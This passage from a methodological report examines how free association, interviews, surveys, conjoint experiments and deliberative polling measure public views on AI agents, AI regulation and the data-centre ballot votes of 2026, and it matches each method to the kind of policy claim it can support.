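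No published conjoint experiment seems to have varied whether an agent asks for approval. The nearest evidence comes from *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), in which people played a game with AI partners. They could choose a partner whose behaviour they could set, one with fixed behaviour, or one with hidden settings. The study's statistical model predicted that people would usually choose the partner they could control, which they also judged more predictable and effective.

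| Method | Do people see AI as humanlike? | Do they want to control what an agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| Free association and metaphors | *From tools to thieves*: more and more metaphors compare AI to a person | No word associations; in open answers to Wheeler and colleagues, 8.8% mention it |
| Interviews and observed use | Gulay and colleagues: people call it a tool but sometimes treat it as a colleague | *Assistant or Actor?*: yes, above all before an email goes out |
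| Attitude surveys | *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*: generally not | Collective Intelligence Project: people are cautious about independent action |
| Conjoint and other choices | Ladak and colleagues: a humanlike body makes harming an AI seem worse | *Controllable Complementarity*: in a game, most choose the partner they can control |
| Deliberative polling | Chang and colleagues: chatbots may be humanlike if users know | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab: yes, for medical and financial tasks |
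| Do the answers agree? | No, but they mostly answer different questions | Yes on the direction, but not on how many people raise it |

Findings contradict each other only if one person could not sincerely give both answers at the same time. Ines could describe her agent as "like a junior clerk", deny that it has intentions, think it worse to smash a robot with a face than a plain box, and want chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Her answers would be consistent because the metaphor is a comparison, the survey is about what AI is, the conjoint experiment is about what would matter if an AI had certain features, and the forum is about how companies should design chatbots.

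Vignette experiments by Pauketat and colleagues show that people can deny that today's AI has feelings, as the survey respondents did, and still readily attribute feelings to a more advanced future system. Participants rated an invented AI as more sentient after reading that it was autonomous.

The closest thing to a contradiction about humanlikeness is that people describe chatbots one way and treat them another. This would be a real contradiction if people who call AI a tool also expected rudeness to hurt a chatbot, but nobody asked the workshop participants about that.

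The forums and the student study gave different results on which tasks need approval. Forum participants were wary of high-stakes tasks, but the students wanted approval least for the task with the highest stakes, checking which version of an assignment to hand in. This is probably because the agent only told the students which file was the final version, and they could check this before submitting it, whereas a payment or an email takes effect at once. *Assistant or Actor?* cannot separate the effects of stakes and reversibility, because its tasks differed in several ways. A conjoint experiment on agents could vary the two independently, for example by comparing a large payment that the user can cancel for a day with a small one that is final.

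### One sample for all five methods

No published study appears to have used all five methods on the same people, but some have combined two. Lundgren and Tallberg gave all respondents the same description of AI, with examples such as self-driving cars and the analysis of medical data, then had them choose between proposals and rate them. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, 200 US adults answered open questions before the related rating scales, so the scales could not suggest answers to the open questions.

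Order would be a serious problem in a study of all five methods, because each gives people ideas they can carry into the next. Free association would have to come first and deliberation last. Even then, someone who had spent an hour explaining how an agent works would no longer answer a survey the way an ordinary member of the public would.

Researchers could reduce the problem by giving each person only two methods. Five methods make ten pairs, so 1,500 participants would provide 150 per pair. That is enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.16, and so to distinguish methods that largely agree from methods that have little in common. After each task, participants would say which AI they had been thinking of. If answers differed only among people who had pictured a different system in each task, such as a chatbot and then a robot, the difference would come from how they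 interpreted the word "AI", not from the methods.

Each method would appear in four of the ten pairs, so the study would need 600 mental model interviews and 600 people in discussion groups. AI interviewers could make the interviews affordable, but people would have to conduct some of them, in case talking to a chatbot makes participants picture a chatbot in the next task.

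## What each method can support in a policy claim

People who cite research on public opinion about AI seldom mention the method. When a senator says that voters want regulation, or a company says that users are comfortable with its agents, listeners have to work out what kind of study could show that.

A policy claim can be about at least six different things: what people think AI is, how many support a policy, which of two options they would choose, what they misunderstand, what they would accept if they knew more, or how they will vote or act. Good evidence for one kind of claim may not support another.

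### What people think AI is

Free association, metaphor questions and interviews can show that some people hold a particular idea of AI and what that idea contains. Claims about what "the public" thinks go wrong when someone uses these findings to estimate how many people hold that idea.

*From tools to thieves* reports that 57 people compared AI to a thief and says this small group "represents millions" of Americans. The paper's own figures don't support that. The 57 answers are 0.48% of the 11,790 valid ones, and the same share of the roughly 270 million US adults would be about 1.3 million people. Even if Prolific users were a random sample of adults, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.0 to 1.7 million.

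More importantly, the count doesn't measure how many people hold a belief, which is what a policymaker would want to know. Each participant gave only one metaphor, the best they could think of. Someone who compared AI to a calculator may also believe that AI companies steal from artists, so 1.3 million could be far too low an estimate of how many people believe this. The group also mixes two complaints that fall under different laws. One participant accused AI of passing off other people's writing and drawings as original, which is a matter for copyright law, and of taking jobs, which is a matter for employment law.

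The 57 answers are still useful because they show that some people have this idea and how they express it. Twenty interviews would have had only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of including anyone who gave such a rare image. A survey could then ask a large sample whether AI companies use artists' work unfairly, and that percentage would be worth quoting.

### How many people support a policy

An attitude survey is the right method for a claim such as "70% of voters support this" if the sample resembles the population, respondents have a view, and the question describes the policy in the claim.

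Even a well-worded question can support two opposite headlines. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) recounts that the US government's 2025 AI action plan sought a moratorium on state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute later asked voters about the states' role. Half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. The institute adds the first two figures and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A lobbyist for a single federal law could add the first and third and report that 66% would let federal rules eventually replace state ones. Both sums are correct, so a legislator should ask for all three figures.

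AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, used a survey of 6,961 people in six countries to argue against the European Commission's plans to simplify its AI rules. Respondents generally rejected letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions. But they wanted only high-risk systems regulated, a position that someone who favours simpler rules could share. The researchers did not ask people to compare the existing law with a lighter one, and only two of the six countries, Denmark and the Netherlands, belong to the European Union.

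AlgoSoc also concludes that citizens are "growing increasingly frustrated" at being powerless spectators of the AI race. The survey took place once, in April 2025, so it can't show whether frustration is growing.

### Which of two options people would choose

Conjoint experiments and forced-choice questions can support claims about trade-offs, but only among the options researchers offered, and only if people would choose the same way when the consequences were real.

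The AI Policy Institute reports that voters choose mandatory standards "over every alternative". For advanced AI, it compared standards with two alternatives, no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Voters also preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, so their preferences form a consistent ranking of standards, then a ban, then no rules. This ranking is useful to a legislator choosing among those three options, but the institute did not compare standards with other options a legislator might prefer, such as making developers legally liable for harm.

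The wording also favoured the winning option. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, whereas the no-regulation option left all responsibility to users, which few people would want for bioweapons. When the choice was between a local data centre with safeguards and no data centre, the option with safeguards led by only 9 points (47% to 38%), with a margin of error of about 8 points.

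Lundgren and Tallberg make a more ambitious claim, concluding from their seven-country experiment that the dominant approaches to AI regulation are "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". Supporting this claim requires measuring preferences correctly, describing each government's policy fairly, and comparing that policy with the preferences of the government's own citizens.

The claim that regulation doesn't match public preferences is best supported for the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the US approach as led by innovation, the market and national flexibility, while American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation. Their other preferences were weak or absent, so the mismatch is mostly about the purpose of regulation.

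The claim is much weaker for China. Lundgren and Tallberg say that China's approach diverges from citizens' preferences on the level of regulation and partly on its purpose. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance. The divergence appears only when Chinese policy is compared with the average of all seven countries. The study gives little reason to think that Chinese citizens want something their government isn't providing.

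"Misaligned" could also suggest that people reject current policy, but respondents mildly supported even the less popular options. Lundgren and Tallberg advise governments that want lasting support to move towards safety, public oversight and international coordination. The advice on safety has good support in most of the countries. An American or Chinese official guided by domestic opinion would find no reason in these data to follow the advice on international coordination.

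### What people misunderstand

A claim that people need a label or a campaign because they misunderstand something holds only if the misunderstanding is common, it leads to bad decisions, and the label or campaign improves those decisions. Interviews can find the misunderstanding and a questionnaire can measure how common it is, but only an experiment that gives the label or campaign to some people and not others can test whether it improves decisions.

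The belief that chatbots look up exact answers in a database is common enough to pass the first test. Nobody seems to have run the experiment for this belief. The closest evidence, the cover-letter study by Rismani and colleagues, is discouraging.

Sometimes people understand well enough and still disagree. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a discussion among political advisers and researchers after the US midterm elections. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, argued that technology executives had failed to explain how AI could benefit ordinary people. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, had told focus groups that data centres power services such as GPS and Netflix, and few of the sceptics were persuaded. They answered that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built.

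That is a reasonable question, and a campaign about the benefits of data centres would not answer it. Some participants also wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. An interviewer could compare that idea with what engineers know, and a leaflet might then help.

### What an informed public would accept

Deliberative Polling is the only one of the five methods designed to support this claim. It needs participants who resemble the people who did not take part, a balanced briefing, and proposals that include the options people care about.

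Companies that took part in the November 2025 forum on agents can cite it to support specific design choices, such as making an agent ask for final approval before it makes a payment. Meta presents the forum as a way for companies to learn what people expect, and calls the 503 participants representative. In its account, Meta does not name any product that changed as a result. A company that claims to follow public input should publish the design decision alongside the finding, so others can check whether they match.

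The Collective Intelligence Project gave the same forum findings from its own international survey and says it will turn its results into "actionable guidance" for developers and policymakers. About eight in ten people surveyed preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that made them slower. Hardly any respondents had let AI handle their money, so this is a preference about a future product. The survey and the forum also aren't independent confirmations if the survey's findings shaped what forum participants read or discussed. A policymaker would need to know the survey's methods before relying on the figure, but a reader who commented on the project's post could not find them.

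A large consultation can still be weak evidence for a policy claim. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that AI tools processed input from over 100,000 people before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and that this contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks that governments signed there. Weinberg doesn't say what the respondents were asked, how they came to take part or which passage of the declaration they influenced. People who choose to answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, however many respond. Showing influence would require comparing drafts of the declaration from before and after the consultation.

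Weinberg also warns that software for summarising consultations tends to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. A government relying on such a summary might miss the 0.5% who compare AI to a thief.

### How people will vote or act

Surveys, conjoint experiments and forums all record what people say, so claims about behaviour need evidence of behaviour. Local votes on data centres in the US midterms of 3 November 2026 provide some. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures across ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 measures, of which that side won 40. In both counts the one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 people voted.

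According to Lundry, the side favouring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. NBC and CBS exit polls found a similar share, with 76% of voters nationally opposing a data centre in their community. Part of that agreement may be luck, because the polls covered the whole country, while the votes took place only where a council or campaigners had put a measure on the ballot.

The agreement also depended on asking about the right place. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A forecaster with only the national result would have expected close local votes.

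A close match between two percentages can also be meaningless when the questions differ. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports that, in August, 67% of Wisconsin's registered voters wanted such a ban. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that campaigners against data centres promoted. But Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) explains that the measure was about whether voters should have to approve tax-funding districts worth more than $10 million, which cities also use for other kinds of development.

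Ballot wording also mattered. Lundry finds that the side favouring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote where the measure named data centres and 64% where it didn't. Bans on data centres of any size averaged 78%, while five measures that only set procedures, such as a public vote on big developments, averaged 51%. These results count against the AI Policy Institute's conclusion that voters oppose only data centres without rules, but they don't refute it, because no ballot offered a choice between a ban and a data centre with the safeguards in the poll.

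These votes also weren't mainly about AI. In a survey by the polling firm TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% named harms from AI. A lawmaker can fairly cite the vote results as evidence that residents of those towns don't want data centres nearby, but they are poor evidence that the same people want limits on superintelligence.

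Estimates of how far the issue influenced votes for candidates range from 1% to 57%:

| Poll | What voters told the pollsters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Data centres influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question on whether they had any influence | 33% |
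| AP | AI data centres were crucial | about 25% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot randomly assigned people to the two versions of its question, so wording caused the 24-point gap between the results. The other differences arise because people can call many issues major but can name only one as the most important. In the NBC poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

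Campaigners tend to quote the large numbers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, reposted an article with the headline figure of 56% in its *Tech Insider* (2026). The article reports that critics of the technology industry read the Democrats' victories as proof of public distrust, and that the group's president called the result a resounding victory. The 56% doesn't support these claims, because it doesn't show how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

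Candidates' wins don't show how much their positions on data centres affected the vote either. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres. They also campaigned in a year when voters cared more about prices and corruption. A conjoint experiment that randomly varied a candidate's position on data centres, along with party and other policies, would better estimate the issue's effect.

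### Whose opinion should count

A poll and a forum may produce different results. For example, US participants in the forum on AI glasses became more opposed to glasses that decide for themselves when to record. A regulator could follow people's views from before the discussions, their views afterwards, or neither.

The best argument for following people's existing views is that democracies don't make citizens pass a test before their opinions count. Existing views also affect whether a rule works. Lundgren and Tallberg argue, from earlier research, that people are more likely to obey and trust rules that match their preferences, and most people who have to obey a rule will never attend a forum. In the discussion Mills reports, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, cautioned against dismissing worries about electricity, water and the environment as irrational, though he thought wider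 anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres.

Deciding which existing view to follow is difficult. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre depended heavily on the alternative offered, so a government that acts on one of the poll's figures is partly following the question writer's choice of alternative.

Advocates of considered judgments start from this weakness. Weinberg describes the tradition of Jürgen Habermas, John Dryzek and Fishkin, in which a decision is legitimate because free and equal people exchanged reasons for it and were willing to change their minds. This argument is especially strong for AI agents and superintelligence, because many people have no settled view of them that policy could follow. But Weinberg concedes that small groups gain depth but lose reach and representativeness, and that sponsors can decide what the groups discuss.

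Others would follow neither polls nor forums, because neither can settle whether an approval step reduces fraud, and a majority may want something that harms a minority. After the landslide results against data centres, Mamo opposed treating them as a national mandate because some regions want the economic development. This argument is strongest on technical questions and weakest on how much risk is acceptable, because experts have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

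The choice between initial opinions and considered judgments doesn't always matter. In the 2023 forum, few participants supported humanlike chatbots that deceive users, before or after the discussions, so the case for a disclosure rule is the same whichever is used. Where the two differ, considered judgments are the better guide to difficult trade-offs, if someone other than the sponsor sets the agenda. A government that follows them should still publish the poll results, because people who didn't attend will judge the rule by the views they already have.

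### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Method that can support it | What must hold | Typical overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public thinks AI is X | Free association, metaphors or interviews, then a survey to count | The cue makes people think of the right kind of AI | Turning a rare answer into millions of people |
| N% support Y | Attitude survey | Respondents have a view, and the question describes Y | Using general worry as support for a particular law |
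| People prefer A to B | Conjoint experiment or forced choice | The options include the realistic ones | "Over every alternative" |
| People misunderstand Z and need a label | Interviews, a questionnaire and a randomised test of the label | The misunderstanding causes the bad decision | Treating disagreement as ignorance |
| An informed public would accept W | Deliberative Polling with a control group | Participants resemble those who stayed away | Presenting safeguards that people asked for as approval of the product |
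| People will vote or act accordingly | Real votes, purchases or field trials | The vote or purchase was about the issue in the claim | Treating "a major factor" as the reason for a vote |

Policymakers can combine the methods when a decision is important enough. Suppose a financial regulator is considering whether banks' AI agents must ask before paying a new account:

1. Researchers ask several hundred people what "AI agent" brings to mind. If most think of a chatbot that only talks, later questions must describe an agent that pays bills.
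2. They interview 20 to 30 bank customers, including some who have never used an agent, about how it decides whom to pay. Ines's approved list would probably turn up here.
3. They survey a random sample to find out how common that belief is, with "not sure" as an option and a question about what people had in mind.
4. They run a conjoint experiment with the features that mattered in the interviews, such as price, approval and who refunds a mistaken payment.
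5. If people are split, or their choices depend heavily on wording, the regulator holds a deliberative poll on the difficult trade-off, such as how much delay is worth how much protection.
6. Some banks introduce the approval step for randomly chosen customers, and the regulator compares fraud, complaints and how many people switch the step off.

The regulator could stop after the third step if nearly everyone wants to approve payments and approval costs little. If money is short, the sixth step is the most important to keep, because customers who say they want to approve payments may click "yes" to every one without reading it.
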